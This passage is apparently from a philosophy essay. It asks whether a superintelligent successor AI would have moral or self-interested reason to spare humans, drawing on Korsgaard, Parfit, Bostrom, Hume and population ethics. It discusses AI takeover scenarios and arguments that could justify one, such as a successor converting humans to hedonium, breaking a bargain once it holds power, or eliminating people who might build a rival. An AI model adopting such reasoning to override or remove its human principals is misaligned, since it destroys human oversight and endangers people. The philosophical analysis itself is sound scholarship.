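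The main objection to Williams is that, on his view, an agent can lack a reason simply because it is bad or strange enough. Parfit's example, which Bostrom also discusses, is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares about his future pain in the usual way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. If nothing else in his motives could correct this, Williams has to say that he has no reason to avoid the agony, which seems absurd. Sharon Street defends this unpopular conclusion. She argues that once we fill in the details of a mind that is consistently like this, it becomes so alien that we shouldn't trust our sense of what it has reason to do. Her argument is most persuasive for minds of this kind, and a successor might have one.

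Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks any agent's own commitments imply more than Williams supposed. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts with a reflective agent's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, the agent needs some conception of itself, such as being a parent or a doctor, that makes certain acts worth doing. It could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because then it would have no reason to do anything. It needs such an identity because it is a being that acts for reasons. So if it takes any of its reasons seriously, she argues, it must value being that kind of being. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's humanity, though nothing in the argument requires a human body. Views of this type are called constitutivist because they derive moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent.

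Next, the argument has to extend from the successor's own agency to that of the people in the valley. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If you are tormenting a stranger and she asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear her words as mere noise. You understand that she is asking you to stop, and Korsgaard thinks that by understanding this you already acknowledge her as someone who can give you a reason. The successor understands every word the townspeople say. If Korsgaard is right, it has a reason to leave the water alone, whatever its goals are.

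This is the least convincing part of her argument. If I value my own agency, consistency seems to require me to admit that you have the same reason to value yours, but it's not obvious why it requires me to value yours as well. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to win without wanting him to win.

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises another difficulty. Even if being an agent commits one to valuing others, someone could reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", which plans and does things much as agents do but lacks that commitment. Korsgaard's defenders answer that humans can't opt out of agency, since even asking for a reason to be an agent is something an agent does. That answer has some force for us, but a successor might never have been an agent in this sense. Bostrom's alien optimizer, which has nothing resembling belief or desire, would be a shmagent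 from the start and could still do things like empty a river.

Moral realists such as Parfit look for the reason outside the successor. *On What Matters* (2011) argues that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever they desire. The same fact can give other people a reason to relieve it. On this view, the sand-counter would have a reason to spare the valley but fail to respond to it, as someone might fail to see that a proof is valid.

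Realists have trouble explaining how we know about such reasons. Häggström quotes Simon Blackburn, who complains that realism of this sort often amounts to thumping the table and saying "it is true that you mustn't stomp babies". Street argues that natural selection would have made us think that pain matters whether or not it independently does, so the strength of our conviction is poor evidence that it does. Realists can reply that we also know from experience what pain is like, and that this justifies the belief. This is a good reply, at least for those of us who have been in pain, but a successor that had never felt anything would have to rely on our testimony.

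Even if Parfit is right, the successor would have a clearer reason to protect some of what the townspeople care about than the rest. He thinks that reasons come from the facts that make things worth wanting, and that wanting them adds no further reason. The townspeople's thirst and terror would give the successor reasons directly, but their wish to go on governing the valley would give it a reason only if self-government were worth having. Korsgaard's theory starts from the value of making one's own choices, so it more easily explains why the successor should respect that wish, even if the townspeople were comfortable without a say.

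Having a reason to heed human preferences does not settle what the successor should do. Parfit thought that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for the agent or those close to the agent, the agent often has sufficient reason to do either. A successor with close ties to its digital minds might therefore be rational to take the water, even though the people in the valley had given it a real reason not to.

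### When the moral truth is bad for humans

If the successor discovers the moral truth and acts on it, the result could be worse for humans than indifference. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true. An act is then right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are probably far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the successor should convert all the matter it can reach, including humans, into what Häggström, following Bostrom, calls hedonium. Hedonium is whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second.

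A hedonist successor would not believe the irrelevance claim, because it would count human pain and pleasure at full value. The hedonium would still outweigh them. The successor would give human preferences no weight of their own. If it frustrated someone's wish, it would count only the resulting distress, so it would have reason to kill everyone quickly and without warning.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, describes an even bleaker possibility, that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure and evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the successor should exterminate everything that can feel.

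In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a compromise in case hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Almost all of the accessible universe would become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, would be kept for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be converted, and civilizations could flourish in ours for billions of years. Bostrom points out that this would be nearly as good as converting everything, "in fractional terms". He admits that anyone who prefers the compromise doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else, but thinks the preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

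Häggström denies that setting aside the Milky Way as a preserve is a way of taking morality seriously, though he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for it. The plans with and without the preserve differ only in what happens to the Milky Way, so he thinks we should judge them by that difference. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where hedonium could have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be worse by many orders of magnitude than anything humans have ever done. He compares defending the preserve as a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

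The fraction would matter if additional pleasure were worth less the more of it there already was, since the hundred-billionth galaxy of hedonium might then add hardly anything. But hedonistic utilitarians normally count each unit of pleasure equally. If they didn't, whether the successor would be permitted to kill us would oddly depend on what it had already done in galaxies we will never see.

A utilitarian who still has to win people over has a better defense. Bostrom suggests that promoting a less ambitious plan may be morally better if it is more likely to happen. Measured in galaxies, the preserve gives up about one part in a hundred billion of the possible good. If offering it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than that, the offer has the higher expected value, and people are surely much more likely to accept a plan that doesn't kill them. But this reasoning applies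 only while humans can still refuse. Once the successor has taken over, it gains nothing by keeping the bargain, and a strict hedonistic utilitarian would break it. The defense therefore works only if the successor keeps promises even when breaking them would produce more pleasure.

Uncertainty could also justify the preserve. A successor that was 99 percent sure of hedonistic utilitarianism might base one percent of its decision on theories that give human lives a special claim. Setting aside a galaxy for humans could satisfy those theories while giving up almost none of the possible pleasure. But if the successor multiplied each theory's probability by what would be at stake if that theory were true, the enormous quantity of pleasure might outweigh everything else. Whether uncertainty justifies the preserve therefore depends largely on how an agent should act when it isn't sure which moral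 theory is true, and philosophers have not settled that.

Other defenses reject hedonistic utilitarianism. If people have rights against being killed, the theory is false and the successor would be wrong to turn them into hedonium. Humans may also have agent-relative reasons to favor their own kind, but a successor wouldn't share those. Bostrom's compromise is advice for humans choosing an AI's goals, on how much they might reasonably refuse to give up for morality's sake. A successor that already knew the moral truth and had no stake in our survival would need some other reason to spare the Milky Way.

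### Handing over to AIs that reflect

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends that humans hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. The essay argues that such AIs could be more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster, and that they would be less likely to overlook an atrocity, such as the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds. It recommends handing over only after testing the AIs on smaller decisions and making sure that they have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy and won't lock in their values too early.

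The essay compares three futures. In the best one, AIs have found the true morality and organize the world by it. In the second, there is no such truth, and AIs follow a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up accepting the total view, its supporters would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. In the third, nobody directs the future by any particular moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. He expects the third if humans stay in charge.

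Much of the argument depends on these guesses. But if there is no moral truth to find, the AIs would have only human values to go on, which matters for the irrelevance claim. Anthropic similarly hopes, in guidelines the essay quotes with approval, that its AI model Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if one exists, and otherwise whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways that people endorsed.

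If there are moral facts, people might not like them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that you have reason to do what you would want to do if you knew more. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason not to, even if they don't know it's poison. On this view, if our wiser selves would care about the moral truth, we should care about it now. But the drinker already wants to stay alive, so the missing fact is relevant to something they want, as in Williams's example of the bottle of petrol. A farmer in the valley may know all about the contented digital minds that could use her water and still want to keep it. To show that she's mistaken, we would need a moral argument about her water, not just the observation that wiser people know more.

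On disempowerment, Bentham's Bulldog observes that giving a rank amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve them, and also compares the handover to electing representatives. The chess comparison works if everyone agrees on what counts as winning, as they do in chess. The comparison to elections omits that voters can remove their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog does say that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through some legal process for humans to take back control. Later on, the essay expects, humans won't be making the important decisions anyway.

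The essay also proposes a version of Bostrom's preserve, in which humans would control the solar system and a large share of resources, and the AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Since most people care little about distant galaxies, both sides could get most of what they want. This seems a better offer to the people in the valley than any the proponents of succession have made. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs that change their priorities when they meet a better argument, and Häggström's argument against the preserve might be one. To make the deal last, humans would have to fix the AIs' commitment to it in advance, which would give up some of the openness that was supposed to make these AIs worth trusting.

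### Creatures too weak to resent

A successor that cared nothing for morality might still spare humans out of self-interest. Much of ordinary justice seems to rest on the same motive. People respect each other's property partly because they want others to respect theirs, and partly because anyone they robbed could retaliate.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, examines a passage in the *Enquiry* where Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. Hume thinks rules of justice exist because they are useful to parties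 of roughly equal power, and here they would be of no use to the stronger party.

We have usually read this passage from the position of the strong. In the valley, humans are the weak creatures, and they keep their river only as long as the successor lets them. By Hume's reasoning, a successor that took the water would be cruel but not unjust.

Many readers take this as an objection to Hume. Zagorac notes the standard complaint that Hume's theory withholds the protection of justice from those who need it most. The theory also allows a tyrant to escape the charge of injustice by becoming more powerful, which can't be right. Hume may have explained why the strong would never bother to agree on rules with the weak, but it doesn't follow that the weak have no claim on the strong.

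The usual defense is that the weak are still protected by humanity, Hume's term for a disinterested concern for the happiness of others. Zagorac argues that this protection isn't enough. This concern extends to every creature that can feel, but people mostly act on it within a small circle of family and friends. Outside some special relationships, Hume treats it more as an admirable trait than as a duty. People also excuse themselves by assuming that someone closer will help, but the valley has nobody closer.

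Hume thought that hardly anyone is indifferent to other people's misery, because we catch each other's feelings through sympathy. He had no reason to consider a mind that lacked sympathy altogether. If the successor lacks it, it also lacks that motive to treat humans gently, and they can only hope that sparing them is in its interest.

### Setting a precedent

In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) tries to show that a successor would have reason to heed human preferences. The work is a letter to a future AI, based on an appeal that Häggström and three co-authors published in 2023. The letter assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates us, and asks it not to kill, enslave or torment humans or ruin the conditions they need to live. It doesn't ask for human control of the future. Towards the end, it asks only for a postponement, perhaps of several hundred years.

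Several of its arguments appeal to things that even a superintelligence might not know. Humans may have hidden safeguards in its programming. It may be in a simulation that its designers built to test whether they can trust it. Another AI, loyal to humans, may be hiding. Aliens who have picked up our radio signals may want to know what happened to the people who sent them. Respecting human property might also persuade future trading partners that their property would be safe.

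A cautious successor might well act on these possibilities at first, especially since its designers would have good reason to test it. But the arguments get weaker as it learns more. If it saw no sign of a safeguard, a rival or an alien for a century, it could reasonably worry less. It could also satisfy some of the letter's other arguments by giving people much less than they want. The letter suggests that humans could be useful as data about evolved societies or as an ornament to show to visitors, and keeping them in a zoo would serve both purposes. The letter does ask the AI to consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful humans before deciding, which is closer to taking their preferences seriously.

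One of Chakrabarti's arguments for sparing humans applies even if no one is hiding from the successor or watching it. However powerful the successor is, it may one day create agents that could harm it. Since nothing travels faster than light, it can't closely supervise agents it sends far away, and their goals may drift. Sparing humans would help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators, which the successor's own creations might later follow.

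We can put this precedent argument as a simple inequality. Let *c* be what it costs the successor to honor its predecessors, *b* what it would gain if its own successor honored it in turn, and *d* how much its honoring us raises the probability of that. Self-interest favors honoring us if

*d* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose the successor would lose 1 unit of value by leaving the valley its water, and being spared later would be worth 500 units to it. If sparing us raises its chance of being spared by half a percentage point, then *d* is 0.005 and the expected gain is 0.005 × 500 = 2.5 units. That is more than the 1 unit lost, so the successor should leave the water. With these values, any *d* above 0.002 would be enough.

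The argument works best for modest requests. A successor would lose little by letting some people keep a river and a great deal by being destroyed, so *b* may be far larger than *c*. If the people in the valley also wanted a veto over what the successor did elsewhere, *c* might rise from 1 to 3, and the same precedent would no longer be worth setting.

It is much harder to say why *d* should be greater than zero. The later mind can reward the successor for how it treated us only if it knows about that treatment and cares. If the successor can design that mind, it can build in a rule against harming its maker and doesn't need to spare anyone to set an example. If it can't control what the later mind values, it's unclear why an example would influence that mind. The precedent is most likely to work between these two cases, with descendants that learn partly by imitation, as children do.

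A conditional norm would do better. Workers pay for the pensions of retired people and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If each generation supported only those who had supported their own elders, anyone who refused to pay would go without support in old age. Successors could follow a similar rule and spare only those who had spared their predecessors. But someone has to start, and humans have not set much of an example so far. Chakrabarti admits that we have not always treated weaker creatures considerately, and a successor that looked to precedent might consider how we treated the animals whose land we took.

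The successor's decision to spare us could also be evidence that its own successor will spare it, even if the first decision doesn't influence the second. This would hold if the two minds reason in much the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should count. Causal decision theorists consider only what an act would bring about, so for them the correlation adds nothing to *d*. Evidential decision theorists also consider what the act indicates, so they would include the correlation if it is real. Chakrabarti warns in a note that human norms developed among beings with short lives and similar minds living close together, and will probably not carry over to the AI without significant changes.

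The successor has less reason to leave the water if it doubts that anything will replace it. *d* is the probability that a further successor will come, multiplied by the amount by which a good precedent would raise the chance of mercy if it did. In the example, a 10 percent chance of being replaced and a 5-point improvement give 0.005. If the chance of being replaced falls to 2 percent, *d* falls to 0.001, the expected gain is 0.5, and the water is no longer worth leaving. If the successor is certain that it is the last, *d* is zero, and so is the expected gain, however large the benefit.

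If everyone knows which successor will be last, the earlier ones may also have no reason to spare their predecessors. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly four successors. The fourth gains nothing by sparing the third, so if it is purely self-interested, it won't. The third can foresee this and has no reason to spare the second, and so on back to the first, which has no reason to spare us. The precedent argument works only if nobody knows which successor will be last, or if some later one would spare its predecessors for reasons other than gain. In the second case, the argument depends on some successor having the kind of moral reason it was meant to do without.

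Telling a successor to think about its own replacement carries a further danger. The successor could prepare for a powerful rival by sparing humans, but it could also try to prevent the rival from ever existing. If people in the valley might build such a rival, the successor would have a reason to watch them closely, and perhaps to get rid of them.

Even a successor that expected no replacement on Earth could still want to be on good terms with others beyond it. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements set norms for everyone, and that we may have both moral and prudential reason to create a superintelligence that respects them. But we don't know whether the host exists or whether its norms favor those who were there first. Bostrom uses the idea to warn humans against caring exclusively about their own species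 or insisting that their norms prevail at all costs. A successor hoping to please the host might let the townspeople keep their river, or it might conclude that they had been selfish to want it.

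## How population ethics weighs existing beings against their successors

Whether the townspeople are selfish to want their river depends partly on how much moral weight to give minds that could use it but have not been created. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, has several incompatible answers to this question.

Suppose ten humans exist and face three possible futures. A life is worth living if its welfare level is above 0. In KEEP, the ten get 80 each and have ten human descendants, who get 60 each. In FADE, the ten get 70 each and have no children, and twenty successors get 90 each. In TAKEOVER, the ten get 10 each, and thirty successors get 90 each.

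| Future | The ten humans | Those who come later | Total welfare | Average welfare | Welfare of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 80 each | 10 humans at 60 | 1,400 | 70 | 800 |
| FADE | 70 each | 20 successors at 90 | 2,500 | 83.3 | 700 |
| TAKEOVER | 10 each | 30 successors at 90 | 2,800 | 70 | 100 |

In TAKEOVER, the ten lose most of what made their lives good, though nobody kills them. The theories below rank these futures as better or worse, but a ranking doesn't settle what anyone may do. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that even people who reject utilitarianism need such a ranking, and that they can add limits on what we may do to bring about the best outcome. For example, someone could believe that TAKEOVER is the best future but that it would be wrong to impose it on the ten.

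### Adding everyone up

On the total view, TAKEOVER is best. In moving from FADE to TAKEOVER, the ten humans lose 600 units between them, but ten more successors are created, who have 900 between them. The humans' loss counts in full as a reason against TAKEOVER, but the additional successors' 900 units outweigh it. The total view therefore does not support the claim that the replaced provide no reason to choose differently.

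Hanson, the economist who thinks of AIs as our descendants, gave an example of this reasoning. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of ems, human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. He gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 to one that reaches it but loses biological humans a year later.

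Caplan complained in another post on Econlib that Hanson's numbers made human extinction a minor downside of progress. Hanson answered that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is "a HUGE harm" if the future as a whole has huge value, which he thinks it does. Both descriptions fit his numbers, because the 0.1-point loss could be larger than every past disaster combined and still be a thirtieth of the 3 points gained by reaching the em stage.

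A small gain in the chance of success can outweigh a loss of that relative size. Suppose a cautious route to ems has an 80 percent chance of success and spares humans, while a reckless route has an 83 percent chance but kills them within a year if it succeeds. If failure is worth 2 either way, the cautious route has an expected value of 4.4 and the reckless one about 4.41. Hanson was rating futures and didn't recommend the reckless route, but anyone who simply maximized expected value on his ratings would have to take it.

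The future can dwarf the present like this because it has room for so many lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, every century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses roughly 10³⁸ potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

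Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of never colonizing them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A total utilitarian therefore has strong reasons to be careful about building a successor. But this caution protects the people in the valley only against dangers that also threaten the long-term future. It would not protect them from a successor that took their water and then filled the galaxies with happy minds.

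The average view ranks FADE highest, with an average of 83.3. It ranks KEEP and TAKEOVER as equally good, although the ten humans flourish in one and have lives barely worth living in the other.

Some philosophers want a theory that behaves like the total view when few people exist and like the average view when many do. Greaves calls such theories variable value views. A simple version multiplies average welfare by *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of beings who ever live and *k* is a constant that nobody knows how to set. If *k* is 10, KEEP scores about 47, FADE 62.5 and TAKEOVER 56, so FADE, the gentle succession, ranks first. If *k* is 100, the scores are about 11.7, 19.2 and 20, so TAKEOVER, the brutal one, ranks first.

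Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount *c* for every being who ever lives, so that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. The scores become:

- KEEP: 1,400 − 20*c*
- FADE: 2,500 − 30*c*
- TAKEOVER: 2,800 − 40*c*

TAKEOVER has ten more beings than FADE and 300 more units of welfare, so FADE ranks above it once *c* exceeds 30. KEEP ranks first only if *c* is above 110, where even a successor's life at a welfare level of 90 would make the world worse.

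A related family of views replaces the single level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse than before, nor equally good. Thornley criticizes these views in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. If one future is better than another only when it is better at every level in the range, then a range from 20 to 40 leaves FADE and TAKEOVER unranked against each other, though both are still better than KEEP.

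### Counting only some of them

Unlike these views, presentism and necessitarianism give the ten humans special standing for already being here. A presentist counts only those who exist at the time of the choice. A necessitarian counts only those who will exist whatever we choose, which Peter Singer calls the prior existence view. In the example, both groups consist of the ten humans, so the scores are 800, 700 and 100, and KEEP wins.

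But presentists and necessitarians give no weight to the ten human descendants in KEEP either. They favor KEEP because it is best for the ten existing people, and they place no value on humanity's continuing. If successors could cure enough diseases to raise those ten existing people from 70 to 85 in FADE, they would favor FADE instead, even though humanity would die out.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who now exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, with aging and other causes of death as the condition. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and a superintelligence that went well would give them 1,000. Counting only expected years, they should accept up to a 96 percent chance that it kills them immediately. Bostrom often still finds high risks worth accepting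 when his models also account for safety improvements, quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is the correct moral stance, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The paper's argument still gives reason to doubt that person-affecting ethics will keep successors away, because existing people may want what a successor can give them more than they fear what it might take.

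Harm-minimizing views give a similar ranking, with KEEP best and TAKEOVER worst. On these views, the harm in a future is the total amount by which the beings who exist in it fall short of the best they could have had. In KEEP nobody falls short, because the ten get their best outcome and their descendants exist in no other future. The ten fall short by 10 each in FADE, for a total of 100, and by 70 each in TAKEOVER, for a total of 700. The successors have no shortfall because they get 90 in every future where they exist.

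Actualists count everyone who actually exists, now or later, given the choice we make. If we choose KEEP, the actual beings are the ten and their descendants. They have 1,400 units in KEEP and at most 700 in either alternative, so KEEP was right. If we choose TAKEOVER, the thirty successors are actual too. Together with the ten, they have 2,800 units in TAKEOVER, at most 2,500 in FADE and 800 in KEEP, so TAKEOVER was right. If we choose FADE, then FADE was right too.

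In our example, whatever we choose is permissible under simple actualism, so the theory can't help us decide what to do. Defenders have tried to repair it. Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*, develops a form of actualism on which choosing a permissible option can never make it impermissible. This addresses a different problem from the one in our example, where choosing any option makes it permissible. A successor that wanted to justify taking over could therefore appeal to simple actualism.

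### Extra weight for those already here

Many people's views probably fall somewhere in between. They think that future successors count, but that those who already exist count for more. Let *w* be the weight we give to a unit of welfare for the ten humans, and give everyone who might come later a weight of 1. The three futures are then worth:

- KEEP: 800*w* + 600
- FADE: 700*w* + 1,800
- TAKEOVER: 100*w* + 2,700

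Setting *w* = 1 gives the total view. FADE beats TAKEOVER when *w* is above 1.5, and KEEP beats TAKEOVER when *w* is above 3, so even fairly mild favoritism toward the living rules out TAKEOVER. Refusing FADE, in which the ten give up only 10 units each, requires much stronger favoritism, since KEEP beats FADE only when *w* is above 12.

If we multiply the number of successors by 1,000 and change nothing else, FADE has 20,000 successors and TAKEOVER has 30,000. FADE then beats TAKEOVER only if the weight is above 1,500. KEEP requires a weight of about 3,860 to beat TAKEOVER and 17,994 to beat FADE. If we multiply the successors by a million instead, FADE beats TAKEOVER only if the weight is above 1.5 million. As long as each additional successor adds the same value, a large enough number of successors will overcome any weight we fix in advance.

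The numbers might be that large. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a survey in which Caviola and Saad asked experts how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. A trillion is about 125 for each person alive today. Bostrom's 10³⁸ would require a weight of more than 10²⁸.

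Giving existing people infinite weight would solve the problem, and Caplan seems to want something like this. He told Hanson that if robots wiped out mankind, even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate the disaster. That is easier to accept for extinction than as a general rule, because infinite weight would make sparing one living person a mild headache matter more than whether a billion successors had wonderful or unbearable lives. People who share Caplan's reaction probably need another explanation for it, perhaps a right not to be killed.

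Uncertainty about which theory is true doesn't help the ten much either. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that if we weight each theory's verdict by our confidence in it, larger populations move us toward whatever the total and critical-level views favor, even if we think those views are probably false.

If you are 99 percent confident in presentism and 1 percent confident in the total view, and you measure value on the same scale in both, KEEP scores 806, FADE 718 and TAKEOVER 127. With 1,000 times as many successors, KEEP still scores 806, but FADE scores 18,700 and TAKEOVER 27,100. This split in confidence is equivalent to giving existing beings 100 times the weight of successors, and that weight does not grow with the number of successors. The result depends on the two views sharing a scale and on multiplying each view's values by your confidence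 in it. In a moral parliament that allots seats by confidence, presentists would hold 99 of 100 seats however many successors there might be.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The calculations so far assume that the happiness a successor would have is some reason to create it. Many people deny this. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their view by saying that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Most of them would not be neutral about making miserable people. A couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child they know would live in agony, but no duty to conceive one they know would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry.

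If the asymmetry holds for artificial minds, the fact that several million of them would be contented gives the successor no reason to take the valley's water to run them. The asymmetry would also remove much of the support for Shiller's proposal that we make way for better-off minds. If the artificial minds would be tormented, that would still be a strong reason not to create them.

The asymmetry is hard to explain, because if a life's misery counts against creating it, its happiness would seem to count in favor. Frick (2020) argues in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing.

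He compares creating someone to making a promise. You have a reason to make sure that if you promise to feed a neighbor's cat, you feed it. You can comply by keeping the promise or by not making one. If you know you'll be away that week, you can comply only by not promising, so you have a reason not to promise. If you'll be home, you can comply either way, and the fact that you would keep the promise is no reason to make it.

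Frick thinks we have a reason to ensure that, if we create someone, their life is worth living. We can comply by creating someone happy or by creating no one, but if the life would inevitably be miserable, only by creating no one. Frick bases this on the view that welfare matters because people matter, and that people are not just containers for welfare. On this view, if we never create a happy successor, there is nobody whose missing happiness we could regret.

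Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones, but that it works only by relying on a second asymmetry, which Frick doesn't explain and which in effect restates the first. The difficulty shows in the comparison with promises. Breaking a promise counts against you, but keeping one earns no credit, or at least none that would justify making more promises. Defenders of the total view dispute whether creating lives is like this. They could say that keeping a promise only gives someone what we already owed them, while a happy life is good for the one who lives it.

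*Against Conditional Beneficence* adds that Frick uses the term "state-regarding reasons" in two different senses, one of which is reasons to bring valuable things into existence. It seems possible to care about welfare for the sake of the beings who would have it and still see some reason to create more such beings. Frick's account is attractive, but it doesn't force anyone who finds the total view plausible to abandon that view.

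The asymmetry could also imply that we should never create anyone, human or artificial, since nearly every life includes some suffering, which counts against creating it, and happiness doesn't count in favor. Pummer avoids this in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* by distinguishing reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it can only make creating it permissible. On this view, humans may build successors with good but imperfect lives, but don't have to. It would be a large further step to hold that the happiness of those successors also permits taking something from the ten to provide it.

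### Problems for person-affecting views

A simpler explanation of the asymmetry is that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while someone who never exists can't complain about anything. But this explanation runs into the non-identity problem again, since a successor built in a rush can't complain about its mediocre life either. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to explain both why we have no duty to create happy people and why we have reason to choose the better-off person when we do create someone.

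In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every view that permits us not to create happy people faces problems. Suppose we must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). Amy and Bobby could be children or two designs for a successor. Thornley calls a view narrow if it permits us to create Amy and wide if it requires us to create Bobby.

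To test narrow views, he adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at 10. Any answer now seems to have a cost:

- If we may still create Amy alone at 1, we may refuse to make her better off, even though doing so would only add another good life.
- If we may create both at 10, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life. Even total utilitarians wouldn't allow that.
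- If we may create only Bobby at 100, then adding an option that would itself be wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last answer to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter then said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser replied that in that case he would have the blueberry.

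Wide views have difficulty with choices made in stages. Suppose we can pull one lever to create Amy at welfare level 1 and, years later, another to create Bobby at level 100. A person-affecting view leaves each choice, taken separately, up to us, so it seems we may create Amy and later decline to create Bobby. But if a single lever had settled both matters, a wide view would have forbidden that result. It is hard to believe that the number of levers matters morally.

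Requiring us to create only Bobby may be the least bad of the narrow answers. Perhaps we owe Amy an explanation once a better life for her is available, even if we didn't before. Thornley replies that this complaint works against Amy, because it makes it wrong to create her at all, although she would have been glad to exist.

A separate problem is that comparing the futures two at a time can produce a circular ranking. For example, a human and a successor might each have a welfare of 50 in the first future. In the second, the human has 51 and the successor never exists. In the third, the human has 52 and the successor has 10. A necessitarian who compares two futures counts only those who exist in both, so the second is better than the first (51 against 50) and the third is better than the second (52 against 51). But the first is better than the third, because the human and the successor both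 exist in those two futures, and their combined welfare is 100 in the first and 62 in the third.

Necessitarians can escape the circle by considering all three futures together. Only the human exists in all of them, so only the human's welfare counts, and the third future wins with 52. The successor's fall from 50 to 10 no longer counts, because someone added a future in which it doesn't exist. Greaves objects that whether one future is better than another shouldn't depend on which other futures are available. Some philosophers, including Christopher Meacham, accept this dependence and even consider it a virtue. Their position is reasonable for small choices about whom to create, but it is worrying to give it to a powerful successor, which could make a being's welfare stop counting by adding the option of never having created it.

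Someone who wants to keep Narveson's neutrality might say instead that adding a happy successor leaves the world exactly as good as before. Greaves reports John Broome's reply that a world where the successor has a welfare of 5 and a world where the same successor has 100 would then each be exactly as good as a world without that successor. The two would therefore be equally good, but the second is obviously better. One could also deny that worlds with different inhabitants can be compared at all, but then a future of happy successors would be no better than a future of different, tortured ones. Presentism has the same implication if the ten humans fare equally well in both futures, and Greaves finds few serious defenders of it.

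### The repugnant conclusion

Critics of the total view raise an equally awkward case, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes Parfit's original formulation.

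A fourth future gives a small version of this. The ten humans get 10 each and 3,000 successors get 1 each, for a total of 3,100, which is higher than in any of the three original futures. The total view can also recommend worse things than neglect. If the ten humans are tortured and have lives at −100 each, 4,000 successors at 1 each more than make up for it, and the total is 3,000. The humans would have a very strong reason against this future, but on the total view, 4,000 minds that barely enjoyed existing would outweigh it.

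Critical-level views avoid these results, since with *c* = 30 every life at 1 makes the world worse. But they imply that adding a life of suffering can be better than adding lives worth living, which is at least as bad. Adding ten lives at 20, all worth living, reduces the world's value by 100, while adding one life of suffering at −60 reduces it by only 90. Greaves calls this the sadistic conclusion, and the average view and the standard variable value views also imply it.

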